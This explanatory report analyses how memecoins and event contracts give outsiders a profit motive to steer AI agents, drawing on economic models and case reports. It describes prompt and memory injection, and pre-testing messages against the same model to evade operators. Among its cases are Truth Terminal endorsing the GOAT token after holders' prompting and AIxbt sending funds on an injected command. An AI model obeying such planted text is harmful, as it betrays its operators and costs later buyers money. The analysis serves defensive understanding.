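# Speculative markets on an agent's actions as a source of manipulation pressure

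## Agents, their principals and the ways outsiders can bet on them

In a speculative market on an agent's actions, outsiders hold something whose value depends on what a particular person or AI system says or does. It may be a crypto token that carries the agent's name or a bet on the agent's next move. Holders profit if the agent acts in certain ways, so they have a reason to try to get the agent to act in those ways. Manipulation pressure is the sum of the resulting attempts.

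Suppose a company runs an AI agent on social media. A stranger spends a few minutes creating a token with the agent's name, buys some while it costs almost nothing, then tells the agent that people love its token and asks it to mention it. If the agent posts about the token, some of its followers buy, the price rises and the stranger sells. The request looks like the hundreds of others the agent gets, but the sender stands to profit if the agent agrees, and the agent and the company may not know that. Early buyers of a token linked to Truth Terminal, an AI-run account on X, did much the same, according to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*.

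### Who may instruct an agent

An agent here is any person or AI system whose words or actions others bet on. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes AI agents as programs that interpret ordinary-language instructions with large language models, plan a course of action and use tools to reach outside resources such as the web. Some also control a crypto wallet, so they can buy, sell or give away tokens themselves.

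A principal is a party whose instructions an agent is meant to follow. An AI agent usually has several: the developer that trained the model, the operator that deploys it in a product, and the user who talks to it. Their ranking is called the principal hierarchy, and some developers publish theirs. An operator can restrict what users may ask for, and the developer's rules bind both the operator and the user.

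Holding a token gives the stranger no place in that ranking, nor even the vote a shareholder has. The stranger has a position (a holding that gains or loses money with an outcome or a price), but got it by trading on a website, and the agent's operator was not a party to the trade. Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist whom *Funding Open Source?* (2026) quotes at length, describes memecoins as tokens that share a project's name but carry no economic rights in it.

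When an agent answers the public, a stranger who writes to it is a user in a limited sense and may ask for whatever the operator lets anyone ask for. Holding the token does not entitle the stranger to anything more. If the operator would not want the agent to promote a token for a stranger, it has no more reason to want this for a stranger who holds that token.

Some projects give token holders a formal say. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) describes Spore.fun, a platform where holders of a "parent" agent's token vote on the traits of its "child" agents, and where an agent "dies" if the market value of its token falls below a set level. These holders openly act somewhat like principals. But because the agent's survival also depends on the token's price, anyone who trades the token has some influence over the agent, whether or not they vote.

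### How a memecoin makes money

A memecoin is a crypto token with no claim on earnings, whose price depends on how much attention it gets. Most start on a launchpad, a website where anyone can create a token in minutes. On Pump.fun, the dominant launchpad on the Solana blockchain, creating a coin is free if the creator doesn't buy any, according to Fire Doji's *Transaction Fees on Pump.fun*. Creators don't need permission from the person or product they name a coin after. Elon Musk announced the chatbot Grok over a weekend in November 2023, and by Monday there were many tokens named after it, according to *Since Grok was announced, more than 400 different crypto tokens* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023).

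A buyer of a new token doesn't need to find a seller, because trades run against a liquidity pool, a pot of tokens and money with a formula that sets the price. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for Pump.fun. If the pool holds *x* units of SOL (Solana's currency) and *y* tokens, every trade must leave *x* × *y* unchanged, apart from fees, and the price of one token is *x*/*y*. A new pool starts with 30 SOL, which exist only as a bookkeeping entry, and 1.073 billion tokens, some of them also notional. Each purchase adds SOL and removes tokens, so the price rises.

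By this formula, the stranger's one SOL, after fees, buys about 34.6 million tokens from a fresh pool. If the agent then mentions the token and its followers put in 30 SOL between them, the stranger's tokens will sell for about 3.75 SOL before fees. The extra 2.75 SOL comes from the followers, who would get back 27.25 of their 30 SOL if they all sold after the stranger. More generally, *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (Gafarov, 2026) describes early profit on a launchpad as a transfer from later buyers to earlier ones.

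Once traders have put in about 85 real SOL, the token "graduates" to an ordinary exchange pool. Only 4,338 of the 655,770 tokens that Marino and colleagues tracked in September 2025 graduated. Gafarov recorded 200,443 launches in 88 hours a year later, and more than half of those with complete records never held more than 1 SOL. Because so many tokens are nearly identical and most are backed by nothing, a mention by a well-known account is worth a lot to holders of the token it names.

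Creator fees are a separate source of income. Before graduation, Pump.fun takes 1.25% of each trade, including 0.30% for the creator. After graduation, the creator's share rises to as much as 0.95%, then shrinks as the token's market value grows. Bags, another launchpad, sets aside 1% of every trade on one of the blockchains it supports and splits it among people chosen at launch, according to Bags' *Claim Creator Fees*. The person who launches a token can name someone else as the recipient with only a username on X, TikTok, Kick or GitHub, according to Bags' *Launch Token with Shared Fees*.

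ClawHub's *Bags*, an instruction file that AI agents can install, states that "AI agents (like you!) can be fee recipients". According to the file, token creators can assign a share of the fees to an agent's username on Moltbook, a social network for agents. ClawHub's security review flagged the file as suspicious.

Giving the fees away costs a launcher little. In the example above, the creator's 0.30% comes to roughly 0.1 SOL, compared with a trading gain of 2.75 SOL. In return, a named person or agent has their own reason to talk about the coin.

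### How an event contract pays

An event contract is a bet that pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), oversees exchanges that list these contracts. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) notes that such exchanges are commonly called "prediction markets".

Suppose an exchange lists the question "Will this agent mention token X by Friday?" Traders can buy Yes or No contracts, usually priced between $0.01 and $0.99 each, according to Robinhood's *What are event contracts?*. A Yes price of $0.40 implies a 40% chance, according to the broker Fidelity's explanation for customers. A trader who buys 1,000 Yes contracts at that price pays $400. The contracts pay $1,000 if the agent mentions the token by Friday and nothing otherwise. The trader can also sell early.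 If a rumour pushes the price to $0.70, the contracts sell for $700 whatever the agent does later.

Some contracts pay in proportion to how often something happens. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* gives the example of a contract on the share of days in a month with an inch of snow in New York. If seven days out of 31 qualify, the Yes holder gets $0.23 and the No holder gets $0.77. A similar contract on how often an agent's posts mention a topic would pay the Yes holder more for each additional day with a mention, whereas an ordinary contract rewards only the first.

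Settlement is the decision on whether a contract pays, together with the source it relies on. The contract's terms fix both in advance. According to Robinhood's *How event contracts work*, "5+" includes exactly five, and if an event is cancelled, the exchange determines the outcome, which may be a refund, no payout or something in between.

These markets are large, but AI makes up a small part of them. Writing in the magazine Asterisk (2026), the head of the forecasting company FutureSearch found that Polymarket and Kalshi, the best-known venues, handle billions of dollars a month, and that about 90% of Kalshi's volume is in sports. Dozens of markets tracked AI, and those on which labs would have the top models by certain dates had $25 million in volume.

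### Three routes from a position to a profit

The most direct way to win a bet on an agent is to change what the agent does. Steering is any attempt by an outsider to do this, by persuasion, payment, threats or planted text. Steering an agent to win a bet on it is outcome manipulation, which means causing or preventing the event one has bet on. AI agents, unlike people, can be steered by prompt injection, which is text placed where the agent will read it, such as on a web page, and written so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In memory injection, the planted text enters the agent's stored memory and takes effect later, perhaps in a conversation with somebody else. Whether steering is worthwhile depends on the size of the position and the cost of the attempt. Economists have expressed this relation in formulas.

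In a March 2026 advisory, CFTC staff warned that contracts that settle on what one person or a small group does may carry a heightened risk of manipulation, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. They gave refereeing decisions in sport as their example. A contract on what one AI agent will post seems to fit the description at least as well.

An outsider can also bypass the agent and pressure or pay its principals. An operator can rewrite an agent's instructions in a minute, and a developer can change a release date. Gas Town, a tool for running many AI coding agents at once, is an example of how payment can work. In January 2026 someone launched a token for it on Bags and assigned 99% of the creator fees to its builder, Steve Yegge. Someone messaged him on LinkedIn about the money, and he posted about the token. By Levine's account, Yegge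 had soon earned more than $290,000, while the token had peaked above $0.04 and fallen below $0.001. Yegge's posts moved the price without any action by the software.

The remaining route is to corrupt the settlement without influencing the agent or its principals. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI settle based on Arena, a site that ranks models by votes. A trader who could swing enough votes would win the bet without any change to the models. Memecoins never settle, so this route exists only for event contracts. The closest equivalent in a token market is price manipulation, which means moving a price through trading or false news, such as a forged screenshot of an agent's endorsement, without changing the event.

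US rules make similar distinctions. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* summarises a core principle that lists three separate things licensed exchanges must be able to prevent: manipulation, price distortion and disruption of cash settlement.

### Theft, insider trading and advertising

A thief who takes an agent's own assets doesn't need a market position to profit. Marino and Juels cite AIxbt, an agent that lost about $100,000 in cryptocurrency when an attacker injected a command to send it. Lobstar Wilde is harder to classify. After a stranger asked for a donation, the agent mistakenly sent far more tokens than it meant to, worth about $450,000 according to Marino and Juels and $441,000 according to CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent ‘Lobstar’ gives away meme tokens after social media request*. The transfer looks like a windfall or, at worst,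 a con, though CryptoRank also raises the possibility that someone staged it for publicity, in which case people who already held the token stood to gain.

Insider trading differs from outcome manipulation in that the insider knows what the agent will do and bets on it without changing the act. US derivatives law is fairly permissive about this. The CFTC's anti-fraud rule does not expressly prohibit insider trading, according to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*, because private information has always influenced prices in futures markets. But an engineer at an AI company might hold Yes contracts on a model's release by Friday and sit in the meeting that picks the date. It is insider trading if the engineer only listens, but it may be outcome manipulation if the engineer argues for Friday, and the engineer might not know which arguments were motivated by the bet.

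An advertiser buys a mention from someone entitled to sell it, and the audience usually knows. In a more awkward case, Levine invented "The Bleebzorx Network" as a joke, and someone promptly launched a $BLEEBZORX token with the fees assigned to his X account. He suspected that many of the readers who emailed him about the token owned it and hoped he would write about it, though columnists get similar tips every day. He did write about it, told readers not to buy, refused the fees and promised never to mention it again, but admitted that even this might push the price up. If the senders did own the token, their emails differed from a press agent's pitch mainly because they didn't disclose their holdings.

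### What would count as evidence

Evidence that a market put manipulation pressure on an agent, and that the pressure worked, must show that someone with a position in the market tried to manipulate the agent and that the agent acted differently as a result.

- A position: someone held a token or contract that would gain from the act, and held it at the time.
- An attempt: that person, or someone working with them, sent a message, offered money, made a threat or planted text.
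- A changed act: the agent did something it would otherwise not have done.

Positions on a blockchain are public, but the addresses that hold them are unnamed. Gafarov had every Pump.fun trade from those 88 hours but still declines to label any group of wallets manipulative, because trading records show neither intent nor a wrongful effect on price. Traders should be easier to identify on regulated exchanges. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a final CFTC rule requires these exchanges to collect trader identity data, and that event-contract reporting will move to the futures regime on 29 January 2027.

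A change in the agent's action is usually the hardest part to establish, because it requires a comparison with what the agent would have done without the message. Researchers can rerun an AI agent with the message removed if they have the same model and context, but they cannot do this with a human agent such as a columnist.

Most reports supply only one or two of the three. The 400 Grok tokens show only that people created things to hold. Gas Town has a documented offer and a post that followed it, but the launcher's stake is inferred, because Levine writes that the launcher "presumably" kept a lot of the coins.

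The available kinds of evidence cover different parts of the problem. Economic models assume that someone holds a position and calculate when a manipulation attempt would be profitable. Case reports on tokens attached to AI agents and their builders tend to describe attempts well but are vague about who held which positions. Betting contracts on AI systems and people record prices and settlement terms. For influencers, streamers and athletes, statistical studies can detect patterns across many events, and prosecutors can obtain private messages and account records, but these agents are human. Experiments on AI agents can isolate the change in the agent's action, though often with no real money at stake. Company commitments and market rules are weaker evidence because they show what someone thought worth forbidding, not how often it happens.

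## What economic theory says about bettors who can influence the outcome

Economic models of outcome manipulation give the conditions under which someone who holds a position, or is about to buy one, would see a net gain from changing the event. For an event contract, the condition can be written in one line.

### When steering pays for an event contract

Suppose a trader buys *Q* Yes contracts at an average price of *p*, and each pays $1 if an agent does some particular thing. The trader then steers the agent, which raises the chance of that act to *b*. A contract that cost *p* is now worth *b* on average, so the expected gain is *Q*(*b* − *p*), and the plan pays if

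*Q*(*b* − *p*) > *C* + *F*

Here *C* is the cost of steering, such as a bribe or the time spent writing messages, and *F* is the expected penalty, the size of any fine or ban multiplied by its probability. A trader who buys 1,000 contracts at $0.40 and can raise the chance to 90% expects to gain $500. That is probably too little to bribe a software developer but enough to pay for writing many messages.

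Once people hold contracts, the purchase price no longer affects whether steering is profitable, because they have already spent it. If steering raises the chance of the act from *a* to *b*, a holder of *Q* Yes contracts has an expected gain of *Q*(*b* − *a*) from steering. So a trader can buy in good faith, based on a forecast, and only later notice that it would be profitable to make the forecast more likely to come true. Holders of No contracts have the same kind of reason to prevent the act.

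Buying pushes the price up, which limits how large a position is worth having. Suppose the price starts at $0.40 and rises one cent for every 1,000 contracts bought. If steering raises the chance to 90%, the most profitable order is 50,000 contracts, because the last one costs $0.90 and beyond that point each contract costs more than it is expected to return. The average price is $0.65, so the expected gain is $12,500. In general, if the price starts at *p*₀ and rises by *k* with each contract, and steering raises the chance to *b*, the largest expected gain is (*b* − *p*₀)²/(2*k*).

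Thin trading therefore gives some protection. In a market half as deep, where the price climbs two cents per 1,000 contracts, a manipulator can make at most $6,250. Weak steering also earns disproportionately little, because the formula squares the difference. In the deeper market, steering that raises the chance from 40% to only 65% is worth $3,125, a quarter of the original gain for half the effect.

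Traders who foresee manipulation shrink the gain further. If they think there is a probability *m* that somebody is steering, a fair opening price is *a* + *m*(*b* − *a*). If *m* is 50%, the price in the example opens at $0.65 and the manipulator can make at most $3,125. Traders can't settle on certainty that somebody is steering, because the price would then open at $0.90, nobody would gain by steering, and $0.90 would be far too high. The market settles somewhere between no steering and certain steering. If steering costs $5,000 including the expected penalty, it stops paying once the opening price reaches about $0.58, the fair price when traders expect steering 37% of the time. Foresight therefore makes steering rarer but doesn't end it. In this example, steering would end only if it cost more than $12,500.

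### The same sum for a token

A token never settles, so the manipulator's gain depends on how much money the agent's act draws from other buyers. Suppose a pool holds 100 million tokens and $1 million, keeps the product of the two amounts constant, and charges no fees. A manipulator buys $100,000 worth of tokens and gets the agent to post about them. The post leads other buyers to spend $900,000 on tokens from the pool.

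| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | Price of one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000,000 | 100.00 million | $0.0100 |
| Manipulator spends $100,000 and gets 9.09 million tokens | $1,100,000 | 90.91 million | $0.0121 |
| Outsiders spend $900,000 and get 40.91 million tokens | $2,000,000 | 50.00 million | $0.0400 |
| Manipulator sells for about $307,700 | $1,692,300 | 59.09 million | $0.0286 |
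| Outsiders sell for about $692,300 | $1,000,000 | 100.00 million | $0.0100 |

The manipulator makes about $207,700, and the outsiders lose the same amount if they then sell. They may not notice for a while, because just after the manipulator sells, the outsiders' tokens are worth $1.17 million at the latest price, which is more than they paid. The loss appears only when they try to sell together. Fees like those on Pump.fun would reduce the manipulator's profit by roughly 5%.

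A failed attempt costs the manipulator less with tokens than with an event contract. If the agent ignores the request and nobody else trades, the manipulator can sell the tokens back to the pool for the original $100,000, less fees, whereas a Yes contract on an act that never happens expires worthless. Even a 5% chance that the agent posts is therefore worth about $10,000.

The manipulator's profit also keeps growing with the size of the position. A contract is never worth more than a dollar, but a manipulator who put $1 million into this pool would make about $716,000 of the outsiders' $900,000, if the outsiders still bought a token half-owned by one holder. Competition reduces the profit more. If rivals had already put $500,000 into the pool, the original $100,000 purchase would make a profit of about $136,000, and less if the rivals sold first.

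### Bettors on both sides

Every Yes contract has a No holder on the other side, so attempts to steer the outcome can meet resistance. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, modelled a firm whose employees bet on whether a project will finish on time and can also help or hinder it. The employees start with different opinions and dislike risk. Each chooses how many contracts to hold and how far to shift the project's chance of finishing on time, and each further shift takes more effort than the last. In equilibrium, all employees who bet work toward the outcome they bet on.

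Part of this effort cancels out, but usually not all of it. Ottaviani and Sørensen measure manipulation by how far it moves the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A given shift in log-odds changes the probability most when the probability is near one half. A shift of 0.5 takes a 50% chance to 62%, but takes a 10% chance only to about 15%. If two equally cautious traders disagree about a project that looks likely to fail, the optimist's estimate is nearer to one half, so the optimist gets more out of each unit of effort and manipulates more. When the project looks likely to succeed, the pessimist manipulates more. If the same holds for bets on agents, a contract on an unlikely act would attract more effort from people who want the act than from people who want to prevent it.

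Bettors who can influence an outcome can still be honest if they prefer one action to another for reasons unrelated to the bet. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, studied two employees who decide each week whether to work hard on a project and also trade on its success. If, trading profits aside, they prefer loafing to hard work or the reverse, by an amount within a certain range, they act as they would without the market and forecast honestly. If they have no preference, they may slack or misreport. An outsider who messages an AI agent is close to having no preference, because sending the message takes almost no effort or money.

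### Moving the number that settles the bet

Traders can also move the number that decides the payout without influencing the agent. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, modelled this for contracts on asset prices and tested the model on Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, which pays $1 if Bitcoin ends the window at or above its starting price.

In one model, a manipulator buys the contract and then buys the asset itself just before the close. The asset purchase loses money on average, because the manipulator has no private information about the asset and pays the dealer's markup. But the contract pays all or nothing, so if the asset's price is just below the threshold, a small price increase can raise the payout from $0 to $1.

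The dealer who sets the asset's price can't tell whether a late order comes from a manipulator or from someone with real news. The more often manipulators act, the less the dealer moves the price in response to late orders, so each manipulation achieves less. The manipulator therefore does best by acting only some of the time. This hurts ordinary buyers of the contract. When the dealer sees that someone has bought the contract, he discounts late purchases of the asset even if nobody is manipulating, so the closing price tends to be unfavorable to the buyer.

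The data fit this account fairly well. After the contract launched in February 2026, net orders on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each close. The increase was about 3.9 times larger in windows where the bet was nearly even. In those windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news would have lasted. The contract was small compared with the market it moved. In the median window, traders exchanged about 105,000 one-dollar contracts, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance.

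Dai and colleagues attribute the manipulation to 821 of roughly 243,000 wallets, which took $8.2 million in about two months, mostly from retail traders. They identified the wallets by their profits, so some probably belonged to traders who were just lucky.

In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and from the middle of the month that average covered the last 60 seconds. Pushing the price for ten seconds now affects only a sixth of the averaging window, so it shifts the result far less, and the late burst of orders largely disappeared. The 921 wallets picked out by the rule for spotting manipulators made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the switch and $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Wallets chosen for past winnings would tend to do worse later in any case, so the change in orders is better evidence than the change in profits. A longer contract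 also helps, as orders rose by only about 7% at the close of Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract.

Contracts that pay in proportion to how often an agent mentions a topic are similarly protected, because one successful message barely changes the payout. But averaging works well for Bitcoin because manipulating the price for longer costs more money. Manipulating an agent for longer may not cost more if anyone can message it for free.

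### Accurate prices do not remove the incentive

Defenders of prediction markets reply that manipulation need not make forecasts less accurate. Dai and colleagues cite a model by Hanson and Oprea in which a manipulator's orders raise the rewards for informed trading and can make prices more accurate. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the price equals traders' combined estimate of the chance of success, accounting for everyone's manipulation. However, they suspect that this result depends on the form of risk aversion they assumed.

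A market can be well calibrated even when bettors manipulate the events it forecasts. Calibration requires only that events priced at $0.60 happen 60% of the time, and likewise for other prices. Suppose exchanges list contracts on 100 agents, each of which has a 20% chance of doing some act if left alone. Bettors steer all of them, which raises the chance to 60%, and traders who know this set the price at $0.60. About 60 of the agents then do it, so the market is well calibrated, but about 40 of those acts would not have happened without the betting.

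The accurate price also gives the bettors no reason to stop steering. A newcomer gains nothing by buying at $0.60 and steering, since *b* equals *p*. But the price is accurate only because the existing holders keep steering. If they stopped, the chance would fall back to 20% and they would lose $0.40 on every contract.

*Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das) gives a more extreme case. Alice and Bob each receive a private hint about something such as the quality of a course. They trade in turn on a market that will settle on the average of their two votes, each 0 or 1, and then they vote. If Bob is likely enough to trade, they end up colluding without communicating directly. Under a common scoring rule, with a market that opens at 50%, Alice moves the price to 20% if she thinks Bob's hint was probably bad. Bob then moves it to 0%, whatever his own hint was, and both vote 0.

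The final forecast is perfect, and Alice and Bob split the organiser's money about two to one. Alice stops at 20% because going further would leave Bob so little profit that he would do better to vote 1 and spoil her bet. When Bob is less likely to trade, prices again reflect the expected result.

Prices can also be wrong for a while. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes how a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024 temporarily pushed up Trump's odds on Polymarket. Even accurate prices are of little use to people who distrust them. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers relied too little on prices when manipulators were in the market, and suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating.

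### Paying for forecasts without rewarding harm

An organisation that wants forecasts can try to pay forecasters in a way that never makes it profitable to cause harm. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call such arrangements principal-aligned. They point out that a market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product release might encourage sabotage. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome, and it is proper if an honest forecast earns the most on average. The paper characterises all the proper scoring rules that are principal-aligned.

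For a project that either succeeds or fails, a payment rule is safe if, for every possible forecast, success pays the forecaster at least as much as failure. A standard rule, which pays $1 minus the square of the forecaster's error, is not safe. Someone who forecasts a 10% chance of success gets $0.19 if the project succeeds and $0.99 if it fails, and so would gain $0.80 by sabotaging it. Subtracting $1 from everyone's payment whenever the project fails makes the rule safe. Forecasters can't change that deduction by what they report, so they still do best by reporting honestly, but someone who forecasts a probability *r* of success now gets $2*r* more from success than from failure, which is never negative.

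The safeguard gets expensive when there are many forecasters. In an ordinary market built on scoring rules, each forecaster receives the difference between their own score and the previous forecaster's. These differences sum to the last score minus the first, so the organiser pays no more for ten thousand forecasters than for ten. But under the standard rule, someone who lowers the forecast from 80% to 30% gains $0.55 if the project fails and loses $0.45 if it succeeds. To remove that person's reason for sabotage, the organiser has to add a bonus of at least $1 for success. The organiser has to offer every forecaster a bonus, because any of them might lower the forecast.

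Shi and colleagues prove that any principal-aligned mechanism with *n* forecasters will, in the worst case, cost on the order of *n* times as much as one without the safeguard. They find a similar overpayment when the mechanism's designer is unsure what the principal wants, or when forecasters can take only certain actions. A flat fee would be cheaper and would never reward harm, but it would not reward good forecasts either. In a correction to the paper, they say a mechanism gives a real incentive only if, for any fixed dummy answer a forecaster might give, there is some belief under which honesty pays better by at least a set amount.

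The cost may be bearable inside a firm with few forecasters. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) designs rules for a manager who forecasts when a task will be done and a worker who does it. A naive scheme rewards the manager for accuracy and the worker for finishing ahead of the forecast. The two can exploit this scheme by agreeing on a late date and having the worker slow down to match that date.

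Bacon and colleagues' solution is to give both people a score that rewards accuracy but always falls when the work takes longer. One such rule, for a task that takes at most ten weeks, is 2*tf* − *f*² − 20*t*, where *f* is the forecast and *t* the actual time in weeks. If the forecast is six weeks, finishing in five scores −76, finishing in six −84, and delaying until week seven −92. Adding a constant would make the scores positive without changing the incentives.

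Public markets on AI agents have no such protection. An exchange that lists a contract on an agent doesn't suffer if somebody sabotages the agent, so it has little reason to pay thousands of traders not to sabotage it. A memecoin has no organiser who could pay them.

### Bets on a principal's own decision

Some bets are on what a principal will decide, such as whether a developer will release a model. If the principal consults the market before deciding, traders can influence the decision through their forecasts alone.

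In the usual proposal, which Oesterheld and Conitzer describe in *Decision Scoring Rules*, the principal opens one market for each option to forecast how well things would go if that option were chosen. The principal then takes the option with the best forecast and voids trades in the other markets. Othman and Sandholm discovered a flaw in this proposal. As *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises it, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may profit by getting a worse option chosen.

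For example, suppose option A would succeed 80% of the time and option B 60%, but the market prices are 75% and 30%. Under the standard scoring rule, a trader's expected profit from correcting a price is the square of the correction. Correcting A is worth 0.05², or 0.0025, and correcting B is worth 0.3², or 0.09, but only if the principal chooses B. So the trader moves B to its true 60% and pushes A down to 50%. The principal picks B, the false trades on A are void, and the trader makes 36 times what it would have made by trading honestly.

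A single expert who advises on a decision has a similar incentive to recommend whatever is easiest to predict if the principal pays for accuracy. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the expert scores 1 for recommending a bad option with a certain result, but only 1/4 for recommending the best option if it has four equally likely results. They prove that the payment schemes that avoid this problem all amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. Under such a scheme, the principal can learn the best option and its expected value but, in general, nothing more. Advisers also may not hold a position that gains when the project fails, as anyone with No contracts on a successful launch does. Insurance law has a similar restriction.

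Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that competition between experts can remove the incentive to steer the principal. In the simplest version, two experts with the same information each receive their own accuracy score minus the other's. An easily predicted option raises both scores equally, so neither expert gains by steering the principal towards it. An expert who lies about the chosen option scores lower than the honest one.

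This doesn't by itself give experts a reason to forecast the untaken options carefully. Earlier work, reviewed by Oesterheld and Conitzer, solved that by having the principal choose at random, giving every option some chance, and scaling up the reward for unlikely choices. A principal who gives an option a 1% chance must multiply its reward by 100 and be willing to carry it out. In the 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, the principal instead picks one expert at random and takes the option that looks best on that expert's forecasts. The experts then have a strict incentive to be honest about the options that might be chosen, and the principal never has to risk a catastrophic one.

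Hudson's result applies to experts whose only stake is their score. Event contracts are also zero-sum, apart from fees, but a Yes holder and a No holder each make money from one particular decision, so both want to influence it. Giving experts in Hudson's contest an outside position would restore their incentive to steer the decision.

In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues study traders with a stake of this kind, who may distort a market's price to sway a decision based on it. Wüthrich, York and Parkes prove in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* that no affordable payment for accuracy makes such people completely honest. A small lie of size *d* reduces the accuracy payment in proportion to *d*², but the money it earns by shifting the decision is proportional to *d*, so a small enough lie is profitable. Doubling the accuracy payment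 halves the size of the most profitable lie but never brings it to zero.

Bribery by outsiders is easier to prevent than manipulation by forecasters who have their own stake in the decision. Wüthrich and colleagues show that a principal with a large enough budget can make bribes too inefficient for a rational outsider to offer. If the decision follows the average of the forecasts, the budget required falls as the number of forecasters rises. However, consulting more forecasters makes it more expensive to remove every reason for sabotage.

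### What the models leave out

In most of these models, the bettor is also the person who acts, such as the employee who slows down or Alice when she votes. An outsider with a token has to influence another actor, and the models don't explain how readily that actor gives in. The steering inequality takes *b* as given, so for AI agents *b* has to come from experiments.

The models also assume that a person tries to steer the outcome only once or a few times, at a noticeable cost. A stranger can message an AI agent thousands of times for almost nothing. If each message has a one in 1,000 chance of working and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 3,000 messages works is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. At one cent each, those messages cost $30, compared with a possible gain of $12,500 in the event-contract example. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that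 refuses one request will often refuse similar ones, so the true probability could be much lower. But a manipulator with access to the same model can test messages privately and send only those that worked, so the operator never sees the failures.

Low costs also change who tries to influence the outcome. Suppose 1,000 people each stand to make $50 if an agent mentions their token. None would pay a $500 bribe alone, and each would rather someone else paid it, but all of them might send a free message. Models with one well-funded manipulator don't account for this pressure, and a penalty aimed at large traders does little to reduce it. The expected penalty is small anyway when the tokens are held in anonymous wallets.

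Finally, the models include harm only when the event changes or a price misleads someone. If an agent receives 3,000 messages about a token and ignores them all, *b* equals *a*, so there is no harm according to the inequality. But the operator still has to filter the messages, and other users may have to wait longer for an answer.

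## Case reports: tokens attached to AI agents

Economic models treat the chance of steering an agent as a given, and reports of real cases give only a rough idea of it. In October 2024, holders of a token called GOAT got the AI agent Truth Terminal to endorse it. In February 2026, another agent, Lobstar Wilde, sent a stranger all its holdings of a token that other strangers had named after it. In May 2026, an attacker took three billion tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Only the GOAT case is a fairly clear example of outsiders steering an agent to profit in a market.

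### Truth Terminal and GOAT

Truth Terminal came out of an experiment by Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand. In March 2024 he had two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model talk to each other. Their conversations drifted into a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene picture from the early internet. In June he trained another model on this material and gave it an X account, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* (2024).

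People were trying to profit from the bot months before it had a token. In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin after a public exchange of posts, in which the bot also suggested a token that only people who had engaged with it enough could buy. The Defiant reported that users then began "farming" interactions with it. Hundreds of others pitched their own tokens to the bot.

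On 10 October 2024 the bot posted that it would keep writing about "Goatseus Maximus" until it existed. Someone then created a token with that name on Pump.fun for less than $2, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024). Several people replied to the bot with the token's contract address, which identifies it on the blockchain, and holders kept tagging the bot in their posts. The next day the bot posted, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana."

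The table shows the token's market value, which is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens.

| Date | Market value of GOAT |
|---|---|
| 10 October 2024, at launch | $4,000 |
| 11 October, before the endorsement | $1.8 million |
| 16 October | $300 million |
| About 24 October | $800 million |
| 17 November, at the peak | $1.36 billion |
| 12 August 2026 | $13.8 million |

The $800 million figure comes from CoinDesk's *As 'Sentient Memecoins' Become Latest Crypto Fad, GOAT Surges to $800M* (2024). The peak is based on the record price of $1.36 in CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus*, and the 2026 value is from Delta's *Goatseus Maximus*. On paper, someone who bought just before the endorsement and sold five days later made about 167 times their money. A buyer at the peak who held until August 2026 lost 99%.

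The endorsement probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Traders also promoted GOAT as the first token with both venture capital behind it and an AI's endorsement, although Andreessen had given his money to the bot three months before the token existed. Press coverage then brought in people who had never heard of the bot.

A smaller episode shows the effect of a mention more clearly. RUSSELL is a token named after the dog of Brian Armstrong, who co-founded the crypto exchange Coinbase. In late October someone mentioned the token repeatedly until the bot named it in a post to Armstrong. The price rose more than 500% and then fell all the way back. An X user quoted by CoinDesk found that one wallet had placed the largest order in days just 92 seconds before the post, then sold 92 seconds after it.

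At least one wallet made a few thousand dollars. The timing suggests that the buyer knew the post was coming, though it could have been luck. The trading record would look the same whether the buyer had prompted the post, which would be steering, or had only found out about it in advance, which would be closer to insider trading.

### Who approved the endorsement

Ayrey had said in July that he approved the bot's posts before they went out. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described selecting among "branches", the alternative continuations the model generates, and said he was unsure what "the agent" was in this arrangement. The Information reported that the bot promoted GOAT without his prompting. Both accounts can be true, since the model could have written the endorsement unasked and Ayrey could still have stopped it.

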